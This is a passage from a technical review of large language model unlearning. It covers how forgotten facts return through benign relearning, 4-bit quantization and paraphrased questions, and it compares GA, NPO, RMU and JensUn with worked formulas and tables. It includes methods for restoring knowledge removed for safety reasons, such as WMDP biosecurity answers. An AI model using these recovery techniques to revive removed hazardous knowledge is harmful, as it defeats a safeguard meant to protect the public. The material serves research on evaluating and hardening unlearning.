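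$c$ may not equal the guessing rate. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although these were supposed to be about different people. The model may have learned how such questions are written or what kind of option tends to be right. Without this control, an evaluator would have mistaken the improvement for recovered memory.

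The control also needs as many relearning attempts as the unlearned model. Recovery can rise and fall during relearning, so researchers often report the best result over several training settings, and that result is partly luck. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies this kind of control by comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one after the same fine-tuning. It studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts such as "Reid Perry, father, Richard Perry" as numbers.

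Relearning can improve the original model too, which makes $b$ too low. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate answers to WMDP questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after GA and 6.2 after relearning on general articles that didn't contain the answers, so the recovered share would be above 1. Putting the original model through the same relearning, as Deeb and Roger did, avoids this problem.

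The answer format affects all three numbers. Feng and colleagues scored biosecurity questions by the probability of either the option letter or the answer text. Relearning brought accuracy back to about the original level when they scored letters, but not when they scored text, especially after NPO. Hu and colleagues found that RMU models easily relearned multiple-choice answers, but they could not get these models to complete sentences correctly. Deeb and Roger's 88 percent therefore shows that the models could recognize the facts again, but they might not have been able to state them without options.

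### Other unlearning methods

Other studies found similar weaknesses in many methods. On the WMDP questions, Hu and colleagues tested GA, gradient difference, NPO, SCRUB, which trains the model to depart from its original answers on the forget set, and a method that penalizes changes to the model's other predictions. The unlearned models scored between 1.06 and 2.19 before relearning and between 4.97 and 6.2 after it. The model unlearned with NPO recovered least.

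*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that models trained to refuse, including with DPO, stopped giving forgotten names sooner than GA and NPO models but recovered nearly all of them within a few relearning steps. This agrees with the low depth score for plain refusal training in the patching experiments, but not with DPO's score, which was higher than NPO's. The two studies used different models, but a state altered enough to change the output of the original model's later layers may still be easy to repair by training.

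Peleg and colleagues report a better result for their method, JensUn++. They unlearned four topics one after another, and the later stages did not bring back facts from earlier ones. But the later training was more unlearning, so it may have been less likely to revive old answers than ordinary fine-tuning on independent facts.

### The same people or the same kind of question

Hu and colleagues call the return of forgotten facts after harmless fine-tuning "benign relearning". In one example, GA made Phi-1.5 forget the books of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented TOFU author. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions that mentioned only one of his books, "Promise by the Seine", and its output again included another, "Le Petit Sultan".

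They attribute this to the connection between the relearned and forgotten material. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared a varying number of times, made it unlearn the lists, then retrained it on the beginnings of the lists, up to "Anthony". The model again produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test when the pair had originally appeared seven times, but never when it had appeared once, so it could not have learned the pair from the relearning text alone.

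The form of the text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in 100 percent of cases, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9 percent, no more often than gibberish did. Lists of English women's names, which resembled the original lists, restored it in 20 percent.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* tested form against topic directly. The study had Llama-2-7B unlearn ten TOFU authors and then asked for their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. The study measured similarity as

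$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and $|s|$ is a text's length. The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.4513 to the forgotten ones, compared with 0.2349 for the questions about the same authors.

The more similar set restored more names after GA, NPO and SCRUB. After 50 steps of GA, relearning on questions about the same authors restored no names even after many steps, whereas relearning on name questions about other authors restored names after a few. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contain the forgotten names, for instance in a sentence about Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace. A retrained model scored zero after relearning on either set, so $c$ is 0 and the restored names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

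*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also criticizes BLUR, an earlier benchmark that found stronger recovery from texts closer to the forgotten topic. BLUR trained for one pass through each set of texts, but the sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When the study trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler led to about as much recovery as text about Harry.

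The filler result may instead have come from the damaged model starting to write normal sentences again, because the score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, which can rise when that happens. The three Harry Potter sets were also almost equally similar to the forgotten text (scores from 0.177 to 0.189), so differences in form can't explain much there either.

The TOFU result is stronger, but it doesn't isolate syntax. The more similar questions share the forgotten ones' sentence pattern and also ask for the same thing, a full name. Relearning may have restored the pattern, as in the template-injection test, or the model's tendency to answer name questions in any form. Name questions about other authors, worded very differently, would distinguish these possibilities.

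The study's second test, on a biochemistry article, has a similar problem. It retrained the unlearned model on sentences from the article, with the answers replaced by unrelated words. This restored nearly all the forgotten information and worked much better than retraining on nonsense questions modeled on the test questions. But the altered sentences still contained the names of the enzymes, so they shared more than syntax with the original text.

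### Rounding the weights

Companies often round a model's weights to save memory, a step called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. With $N$ bits per weight, the spacing between the available values is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\max |w|$ is the largest absolute weight in a group. If it is 200, the spacing is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 40 to 44. With 4 bits, both values round to 50 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 40.6 and 43.8, so most of it remains.

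The researchers unlearned BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books with GA and NPO. For methods that also protected utility, they report that models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. After 8-bit rounding, the scores stayed close to those at full precision.

They also rounded the original and retrained models, so corrected shares can be calculated. The table uses word-overlap scores on questions about the forget set. Rounding alone lowers the original model's score, so $b$ and $c$ in the formula are the scores of the rounded original and rounded retrained models. "Prediction penalty" means a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

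| Model | News, full | News, 4-bit | Share recovered | Books, full | Books, 4-bit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | – | 59.4 | 36.8 | – |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 36.0 | – | 28.9 | 24.1 | – |
| GA, retain loss | 28.9 | 50.1 | 77% | 2.9 | 33.7 | 76% |
| GA, prediction penalty | 27.1 | 50.9 | 81% | 15.1 | 34.6 | 83% |
| NPO, retain loss | 46.1 | 51.4 | 84% | 13.4 | 31.9 | 61% |
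| NPO, prediction penalty | 36.6 | 53.7 | 96% | 13.7 | 34.2 | 80% |

So the effect largely survives the correction, although some of it was present before rounding. At full precision, the model unlearned using NPO with a retain loss still had 42 percent of the original model's advantage over the retrained model on the news articles.

Rounding doesn't simply recreate the original model. After GA with a retain loss, rounding recovered 76 percent of the original's advantage on questions about the books but only 6 percent of its advantage at continuing their text word for word. Rounding can also repair damage from unlearning. NPO without a retain loss reduced the news model's scores on forgotten and retained questions to zero, and rounding raised them to 25.4 and 27.9, respectively.

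Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the recovery after rounding to small weight changes, caused by retain losses and low learning rates. Unlearning in the MUSE benchmark, which they used, has a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in Llama 3 8B's original training. They therefore tried larger updates to only the parts of the network that responded most to the forget set. For NPO with a retain loss, this lowered the rounded model's word-for-word score on the books from 66.0 to 0 and its question score from 31.9 to 24.4, about the level of the rounded retrained model. With the prediction penalty, however, the question score rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9.

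Follow-up papers from 2026 agree that quantization can restore unlearned knowledge, but they disagree about how much. *QUAIL* (2026) found recovery rates above 80 percent in some settings. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that knowledge of news articles rose from about 13 to 54 percent of its original level. In *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), forgotten knowledge returned with every gradient-based method, but the measured gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07. Rounding to 4 bits therefore doesn't necessarily restore most of what a model has unlearned.

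The study of loss landscapes also suggests a different explanation, in which rounding acts as a small disturbance to the weights. If the model forgets only within a narrow range of weight values, many small disturbances could bring the facts back, even if they don't return the weights to their old values. Adding random noise of the same size as the changes made by rounding would help tell these explanations apart. If noise restored as much as rounding did, the narrow range would be enough to explain the recovery.

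### Why small weight changes fit two explanations

*Forgetting That Sticks* estimates that unlearning changes each weight of Llama-3.1-8B by around 0.000001, while the values in one common 4-bit format are about 0.00084 apart. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, only about one in 840 would round to a different value after unlearning. The changes can still suppress a fact at full precision because training adjusts billions of weights together to lower the same probabilities. Rounding removes most of these changes and enlarges the few that remain.

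Intact storage predicts this pattern, since weights that have hardly moved can still connect Reid with Richard. Incomplete optimization predicts it too, because early stopping, low learning rates and retain losses all keep the weight changes small.

Making the changes larger doesn't decide between the explanations either, because a large update might destroy the link between Reid and Richard or suppress it more strongly. *QUAIL* trains the model until the difference between its output scores and the original model's is large enough to survive rounding. This reduces recovery after 4-bit rounding on three data sets, but a model could meet the requirement by suppressing the answer more strongly.

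The distance that weights move is also a poor guide to how easily facts return. Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning done with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, is easier to reverse, but their WMDP scores don't clearly show this. Relearning raised the score from 1.67 to 5.2 after GA with LoRA, and from 1.27 to 6.2 after GA on all the weights. The direction of the change also matters. A rank-one edit can redirect everything a model says about Stephen King, while a much larger change elsewhere could leave facts about him intact.

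Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, connect weights and relearning through the speed of recovery. They retrain the unlearned model on the forget set and add up its excess error over time, so a model that relearns slowly gets a higher score. For gradient descent on a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), they prove that the score is at most

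$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\bigl(L_{\text{unlearned}} - L_{\text{relearned}}\bigr)$$

Here the two $L$ terms are the losses on the forget set before and after relearning, and $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Their unlearning method combines GA with repeated small steps toward random weights to make relearning harder.

This is an upper limit, so raising it doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Neural networks also don't have convex losses, and Tran and Woo work mainly with image models. More importantly, they relearn the forget set itself, which supplies the missing information, so fast relearning could mean either that a trace remains or that the material is easy to learn.

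### What recovery says about the cause

If the unlearned model recovers the facts and a suitable control doesn't, that is strong evidence that information about them remained in the weights. But accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it can't show how strong the remaining trace of a fact was. A corrected share of 0.84 therefore doesn't mean that 84 percent of each fact was intact.

As with changed prompts, the fact can count as fully recovered whether unlearning blocked the link between Reid and Richard or only weakened it. Relearning on other people's fathers may remove the block, or it may make the model more likely to answer questions about fathers, so that even a weak link puts Richard ahead of the other names.

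The evidence is mixed on whether deeper unlearning makes forgotten facts harder to recover. On TOFU and Harry Potter, Hu and colleagues recovered more than 70 percent of the forgotten keywords after shallow unlearning, but recovery became harder as unlearning went deeper, as under-optimization predicts. However, when Deeb and Roger made RMU stronger on the historical dates, relearning still brought accuracy on the held-out dates back to a high level, even after retain accuracy had dropped to 25 percent. With RMU, then, limiting unlearning to preserve utility can't be the main reason the dates survived.

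## Running unlearning longer or harder

If facts leak because unlearning stopped too soon, more steps or larger updates should bring accuracy on unseen wordings down to the retrained model's level. But the model may lose its other abilities before that happens, or the updates may stop affecting accuracy on unseen wordings however long training continues.

### How the updates change during unlearning

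GA pushes harder as a token becomes less probable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues show this by writing its gradient for each token as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

where $p$ is the token's probability after the preceding text. The factor $1/p$ grows without limit as $p$ falls. The other factor shrinks at the same time, so the product doesn't explode, but it doesn't fade either. A language model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own score is $1-p$. If "Richard" has a probability of 0.90, GA pushes its score down with a strength of 0.10. At a probability of 0.01 the strength is 0.99, and it stays close to 1 from then on.

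NPO behaves differently. Let $r = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the response's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The NPO loss for one response is then $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta-1}}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta r = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

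because $\nabla_\theta r = r\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta$. The last factor is GA's gradient, and the fraction in front of it is the weight $W$, which falls from 1 towards 0.

How soon this happens depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to 0.02 once the loss on the response has risen by 4.6 nats (each nat divides the probability by about 2.7). With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) use in their benchmark *MUSE*, it takes 46 nats. The loss on a 20-token answer rises by 46 nats if each token becomes ten times less probable. But it also rises by 46 nats if the whole increase comes from the sentence pattern and "Richard" stays as probable as before. The updates would then nearly stop for the name too, although the model could still produce it.

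To see how gradient ascent (GA) affects other knowledge, Wang, Zhou and colleagues calculated the dot product between the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the loss, for both the forgotten data and other data. A negative value means a step damages the model on that data. They removed 5 percent of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B in about 60 steps. The values for the two sets of data fell together and reached a similar size, with the worst damage between steps 20 and 40. Because the damage adds up over the steps, values near zero later on don't mean the model recovered.

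The early layers changed most. If those layers build the representation of a name that different wordings share, as Geva and colleagues' account suggests, then strong GA does change that shared representation. But it also changes parts of the model that other facts depend on. Multiplying each token's term by a power of that token's probability counteracts the factor $1/p$, and in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' test this made the damage to other data much smaller than the effect on the forget set.

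### How much one wording affects another

Early in training, the effect on an unseen wording depends on how far its gradient overlaps with that of the trained wording. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the trained wording and $g_u$ the gradient on the unseen one. A small GA step changes the weights by $\eta g_t$, which changes the two losses by about

$$\Delta \ell_t \approx \eta\,|g_t|^2, \qquad \Delta \ell_u \approx \eta\; g_u \cdot g_t = \eta\,|g_u|\,|g_t|\cos\varphi$$

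where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. If they are equally long and the cosine is 0.3, the loss on the unseen wording rises 0.3 times as fast. Raising the loss by 10 nats on the trained wording therefore raises it by about 3 on the other. If both wordings originally gave "Richard" a probability of 0.90 and the whole change affects that name, its probability falls to 0.00004 after the trained wording and 0.045 after the unseen one. About one sample in 22 would still contain the right answer.

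The same arithmetic gives the damage to other knowledge. A retained fact whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with $g_t$ loses 1 nat of log-probability while the loss on the unseen wording rises by 3 nats. To raise the loss on the unseen wording by 10 nats, GA would have to raise it by about 33 on the trained wording, which would lower the retained fact's log-probability by 3.3 nats and divide its probability by 28. In this approximation, longer training never improves this three-to-one ratio. A retain loss can improve it by opposing the part of the update that harms retained text. However, if raising the loss on the unseen wording depends on that same part, the retain loss also preserves the leak.

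The approximation holds only for small steps, and a change of 10 nats is far too large. The push on "Richard" grows almost tenfold as the name becomes improbable, so the gradients change in length. They also change direction, which can raise or lower the cosine. Common optimizers such as AdamW also rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the model doesn't move exactly along $g_t$. The 3-nat figure is therefore a reasonable guess early in training but a poor one by the end.

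### Utility collapse and early stopping

MUSE showed in 2024 that unlearning can also wipe out knowledge the model was meant to keep. It measures verbatim recall (continuing a passage) and knowledge recall (answering questions about the texts) on news articles and Harry Potter books. GA and NPO without a retain loss reduced both scores to 0 on both collections, but only because the models no longer answered anything correctly. Their scores for knowledge of the retained texts also fell to 0.

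Lee and colleagues did use early stopping, ending training after the first epoch (a full pass through the data) in which the score on retained knowledge fell below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if it never did. On the news articles, the original model scored 55.2 and the retrained model 55.0, so almost any damage would end the run. Under this rule, GA and NPO must have gone from about 55 to 0 within one epoch, so checking once per epoch was too infrequent to stop them before they collapsed. On the books, the original model already scored below the retrained one, 66.9 against 74.5, which suggests that many runs there stopped almost immediately.

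With a retain loss, GA and NPO show a tradeoff between forgetting and utility. On the news articles, GA lowered knowledge recall from 63.9 to 31.0, just under the retrained model's 33.1, but knowledge of the retained articles fell by half, to 27.3, a drop that few developers would accept. NPO kept more of the retained knowledge, at 40.5, but lowered knowledge recall only to 54.6, which left 70 percent of the original model's advantage over the retrained one.

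Singh and colleagues tested larger updates more directly. They made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn 100 little-known historical facts by training on one wording of each question for 60 epochs. They varied the learning rate to change the size of the updates. In the table, a fact counts as revealed if the model gives it in response to any paraphrase (worst-case scoring). The win rate compares the unlearned model's answers to general requests with the original model's, so 0.50 means equal quality.

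| Method | Learning rate (millionths) | Facts revealed | Retained questions | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 76% | 52.6% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 5 | 42% | 60.4% | 59.9% | 0.26 |
| Gradient difference | 10 | 0% | 58.9% | 58.4% | 0.21 |
| NPO | 7 | 11% | 24.8% | 57.8% | 0.15 |
| NPO | 10 | 1% | 14.9% | 57.2% | 0.11 |
| SimNPO | 20 | 29% | 70.2% | 58.0% | 0.12 |
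| SimNPO | 50 | 8% | 55.4% | 46.4% | 0.01 |
| RMU | 10 | 35% | 51.1% | 58.6% | 0.39 |
| RMU | 20 | 19% | 51.8% | 56.6% | 0.38 |
| RMU | 70 | 12% | 46.9% | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| RMU | 100 | 14% | 41.1% | 44.8% | 0.20 |

The results for gradient difference fit the incomplete optimization explanation. Doubling the learning rate cut leakage under unseen wordings from 42 percent to zero, while accuracy on retained questions and MMLU barely changed. The facts come from pretraining, so there is no model retrained without them for comparison, but the answers are specific dates, names and places that a model could rarely guess.

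This success came with severe damage to the model, whose win rate was already very low at the lower learning rate. Singh and colleagues attribute such low win rates largely to models that repeat single tokens. Accuracy on retained questions hides the damage because the model had trained on their answers. Still, the model answered more than half of the retained questions correctly, so general damage alone can't explain why it failed on every forgotten fact.

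Larger updates helped less with other methods. With NPO, the model revealed almost nothing at the higher learning rate but also lost most of its accuracy on retained questions. With RMU, raising the learning rate from 2e-5 to 1e-4 lowered the share of revealed facts only from 19 to 14 percent, while MMLU fell by 12 points. A heavier retain loss has the opposite effect from a higher learning rate. When Singh and colleagues increased its weight for gradient difference from 0.95 to 0.98, the share of revealed facts rose from 16 to 67 percent.

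Their own method, JensUn, avoids much of this trade-off by starting gently. It trains the model toward the reply "No idea" and measures the distance from that reply with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. If the original model gives the first token of the refusal a probability $q$, the total strength of the gradient on the token scores is

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

compared with $2(1-q)$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here amounts to ordinary training on the refusal. At $q = 0.001$, these are about 0.007 and 2.0. The retain loss has a gradient of zero at the original weights, because it only penalizes departures from the original model's predictions. Ordinary refusal training therefore begins with large changes that nothing opposes.

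JensUn also shows that early stopping can be the wrong choice. The model no longer gave any of the forgotten facts after 100 steps, but its accuracy on retained questions had dropped during the first 50 and returned to its original level only around step 175. JensUn's win rate was 0.48, the highest of any unlearned model in the table, and Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++ also removed leakage while keeping utility. Removing leakage therefore does not always reduce utility.

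Most methods still show the trade-off on newer benchmarks. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on direct questions and on questions that require several steps of reasoning. It measures forget quality as the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost. On Llama-3.1-8B, PALU, which flattens the model's predictions for the first tokens of an answer, reached a forget quality of 93.0 percent on facts from Wikidata but kept only 49.9 percent of the original model's score on a set of reasoning tasks. RMU kept 99.2 percent of that score but removed little of the target knowledge.

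These figures compare different methods, not shorter and longer runs of one method, so they don't show that PALU's damage came from running unlearning longer or harder. The 93.0 percent also can't hold for every type of question, because a breakdown by type for the same model puts PALU between −26.0 and 80.6 percent. A negative value means accuracy rose after unlearning. GA's forget quality also varied by type. It was 72.0 percent on direct questions but only 33.3 percent on questions the model could answer by eliminating other candidates.

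### Between the original and the unlearned weights

If unlearning removes the exact text first and the knowledge later, stopping early would leave exactly the kind of leak that paraphrases reveal. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, report a pattern of this kind. They mixed the original weights $\theta_0$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ in different proportions,

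$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u$$

and tested the resulting models. At $t = 0.5$, every weight is halfway between its old and new value. On MUSE, the mixed models stayed close to the original for much of the way and then changed quickly. Verbatim recall fell first and knowledge recall later. Cheng and Amiri conclude that models first stop reproducing the text and only afterwards forget what it says.

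But training can follow a curved path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_u$ and may never produce the intermediate models on this straight line. A mixture at $t = 0.5$ is therefore not equivalent to a model that has completed half of its training steps, and the order along the line may differ from the order during training.

One score may also fall more easily than the other. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of every correct token from 0.99 to 0.95. The chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly drops from 61 to 8 percent, but the chance of giving a two-token answer only drops from 98 to 90 percent. MUSE counts partial overlap, which reduces this difference, but one wrong token can still make the rest of a long continuation diverge from the original. Verbatim recall could therefore fall first even if unlearning weakened both kinds of memory at the same rate.

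Cheng and Amiri also mixed the weights of unlearned models with those of retrained ones. With most methods, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly between the two, even when both models were about equally useful. They take this as a sign that the two models work differently inside. Only NPO seemed similar to retraining. The evidence is indirect, but it is a reason to doubt that more steps would bring most unlearned models closer to the retrained one.

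### Forgetting that spreads and then stops

In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked how forgetting spreads during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 120 pairs of facts about 12 invented people. In each pair, one fact can be inferred from the other by common sense. For example, a patient who needs regular insulin injections probably has diabetes. They then ran GA for ten epochs on the inferable facts, such as the diabetes, but not on the facts they can be inferred from.

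The model increasingly forgot the related facts too, but this stopped toward the end of training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain both observations with the overlap of gradients. If $v$ is the change in the weights, its component in the direction of a related fact is

$$v' = |v|\,\cos\varphi\; u'$$

where $u'$ is a vector of length 1 along the related fact's gradient. While the model still knows about the diabetes, the gradients for the diabetes and the insulin point in similar directions, so each update weakens both. Once it has forgotten the diabetes, they argue, the gradient for that fact no longer points to where the model stored it. The overlap then loses its meaning, and further updates no longer weaken the insulin fact.

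This account is plausible because GA's gradient doesn't vanish when the fact is gone. The weights keep moving, but in directions that may have little to do with either fact, which would also explain why utility keeps falling. A simpler explanation is that the scores had reached their lowest possible level. The study measures word overlap, which can stay above zero because a wrong answer about John's treatment can still share words with the right one.

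The remedy that Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose helps to decide between these explanations. Instead of running more GA, UIPE takes the total change so far and extends it:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{UIPE}} = \theta_{\mathrm{original}} + (1+\alpha)\,v$$

When GA stopped making progress, they continued in the accumulated direction instead of taking new GA steps. Recall of both the targeted and the related facts fell further, with a slight loss of utility, so the scores had not yet reached their lowest level. This suggests that GA stalled because its later steps pointed the wrong way, rather than because there were too few of them.

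Extending the change does not work in every case. On TOFU, it helped only slightly when the forget set contained a tenth of the authors, and with GA, extending the change too far made forgetting worse again. The related facts are also not paraphrases. A paraphrase such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry" has more in common with the trained sentence than insulin has with diabetes, so forgetting might spread further across paraphrases before it stops.

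The same experiment suggests a limit on what longer unlearning should achieve. After GA, models that had learned the related facts recalled more of the targeted ones than a model that had never seen them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model infers the diabetes from the insulin. If the insulin fact belongs to the retain set, a retrained model could make the same inference. A correct answer reached this way is not leakage, and no amount of GA on the diabetes fact should be expected to prevent it.

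### When unlearning has to teach something new

A small, exactly solvable model shows how slow GA can be. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) consider a classifier that predicts a label $y$, either 1 or −1, from three numbers. The first, $s = cy$, is a shortcut that always reveals the label. The other two are scaled versions of $z_1$ and $z_2$, each 1 or −1 at random. The product $z_1z_2$ equals $y$ in the retain set and $-y$ in the forget set.

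The scaling makes the two groups cancel out in the full data, even if the forget set is a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. A model trained on the full data therefore relies on the shortcut and never learns to use the product. Without the forget set, the product becomes useful, and a retrained model eventually relies on it so heavily that the shortcut hardly matters by comparison. To match the retrained model, unlearning has to teach the original model a feature it never learned.

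The classifier computes

$$f(s, \tilde z) = as + \tfrac{1}{2}(u^\top \tilde z)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(v^\top \tilde z)^2$$

where $\tilde z$ is the scaled pair and $a$, $u$ and $v$ are the weights. Training starts with $a = 0$ and with $u$ and $v$ at the same small size $\delta$. It uses the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, and follows gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps.

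Suppose the original and the retrained model each train for a time $T$. Let $\tau_{\mathrm{GA}}(T)$ be the time that GA, starting from the original model, needs to reach the retrained model's ratio between the strengths of the shortcut and the product. The theorem states that for every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\tau_{\mathrm{GA}}(T)}{T} \ge 1-\zeta$$

provided that $\delta$ is small enough or the shortcut strength $c$ is large enough. With $\zeta = 0.1$, for instance, GA needs at least 90 percent of the retraining time in the limit of long training.

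GA succeeds here because the product predicts the opposite of the label in the forget set, so raising the loss on that set teaches the model to use the product in the way that is right for the retain set. Time in this theorem also doesn't measure compute, since a GA step on a small forget set takes much less compute than a retraining step on all the remaining data.

This classifier differs considerably from a language model. It has only three inputs and no other abilities to lose, and its forget set was built to hide a useful feature. Removing the sentence about Reid Perry from a language model's training data wouldn't normally make the model learn anything new, except perhaps a better guess at his father's name. Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers. Some left the features close to the original model's, while others changed them a lot without bringing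 them closer to the retrained model's. This fits the idea that a large change isn't necessarily the right one, but none of these experiments used text.

By contrast, another theoretical result, from 2025, shows that a single GA step of the right size is enough in some simple networks. The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about the network and the data. One step could plausibly match retraining if retraining would leave most of the model unchanged, but it can't if retraining would replace the feature that the model relies on. Developers can't use either proof to work out how many steps a language model needs.

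### Too few steps or no signal

In Dolgova and colleagues' classifier, GA needs more time, but extra training never helps if unlearning instead trains on random labels for the forget set. The ratio between the shortcut and the product then settles at $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, even with ordinary training on the retain set added. With a forget set of 1 percent, that is about 50, while under retraining the ratio goes to zero.

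A language model that leaks a fact could have either intact storage or incomplete optimization. Gradient ascent (GA) can keep raising the loss on the Perry sentence indefinitely while the model still completes "The father of Reid Perry is" with "Richard". If the gradients for the two wordings stop overlapping before the model forgets the fact, more steps won't make it forget further.

The news articles in MUSE may be an example. After NPO with a retain loss, the model's verbatim recall was 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8. A test that uses losses to recognize training texts also showed that the model gave the articles abnormally low probability. On the exact text, unlearning had gone further than retraining would, yet the model still answered many questions about the articles. It had trained enough on the articles' wording, but that training carried over poorly to the questions.

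In Singh and colleagues' experiments, running unlearning longer reduced leakage with gradient difference but not with NPO. They trained Phi-3 Mini to unlearn paragraphs about ten famous people from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, for either five or ten epochs. With gradient difference, the share of plain questions for which some paraphrase revealed the answer fell from 22.1 percent after five epochs to 9.2 percent after ten, so five epochs had been too few. Accuracy on comparable retained questions fell only from 40.4 to 37.6 percent. With NPO, the share of plain questions whose answers leaked was 50.4 percent after five epochs and 52.7 percent after ten.

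Either NPO's fading weight or a balance between its forget and retain losses could explain why it made no progress. Raising the learning rate fivefold over five epochs did lower the share of revealed answers from 72.5 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on retained questions also fell, from 54.0 to 38.0 percent.

A drop in leakage doesn't show that the facts are disappearing from the weights. Singh and colleagues ran gradient difference on their historical facts for 200 or 400 steps, this time with several phrasings of each question, and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated general knowledge. This relearning raised leakage from 2 to 51 percent of the facts in the 200-step model and from 1 to 48 percent in the 400-step model. Doubling the steps barely changed how many facts could be recovered, which fits intact storage better than under-optimization. Longer training made more difference with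 JensUn. When the relearning data covered questions close to the forgotten topics, 23 percent of the facts returned after 200 steps of unlearning, but only 3 percent after 400.

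## Varying the texts used in learning and unlearning

Longer training changes how far unlearning goes but not the wording of the forget set. If only the amount of training matters, many steps on one sentence should eventually work as well as the same number spread over several wordings. But using more wordings should help, even with the same amount of training, if the range of wordings matters. Researchers can vary the wordings both when a model learns a fact and when it unlearns it.

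### Learning from one description or several

Wu and colleagues trained some models on a single sentence for each of the 862 invented facts and others on three paraphrases of each. To unlearn 100 of the facts, they used either the training sentences, one new wording per fact, or three new wordings per fact. They then tested the models on wordings that had appeared in neither phase.

Their score is the probability the model assigns to the last part of the fact, given everything before it in the sentence. In "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry", this is the probability of "Richard Perry". The table gives the average scores before unlearning.

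| Model | One description: training text | One description: unseen wording | Three descriptions: training text | Three descriptions: unseen wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

After training on one description, the models scored almost perfectly on that sentence but only about half as well on other wordings. Some of the score on unseen wordings may come from guessing. In "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", the last part of the fact is "father", which a model could guess from the shared surname. The study didn't test a model that had never learned the facts, so it can't show how much guessing contributes. Llama2-7B made five passes through its training texts with either one description or three, so three descriptions also meant three times as much training.

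To measure unlearning, the researchers divided the scores on forgotten and retained facts by their starting values and plotted one against the other as unlearning continued. The area under this curve is 1 if the model forgets the targets without losing anything else, and 0.5 if it loses both at the same rate. A method can't improve this measure just by running longer, so it helps separate the effect of coverage from that of the amount of training.

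They tested GA and a method called task vectors, which trains a copy of the model on the forget texts until it overfits and then subtracts the resulting change in the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of unlearning. The next table shows the area for unseen wordings, averaged over the three models.

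| Texts used for unlearning | GA, learned from one description | GA, learned from three | Task vectors, learned from one | Task vectors, learned from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| One new wording | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
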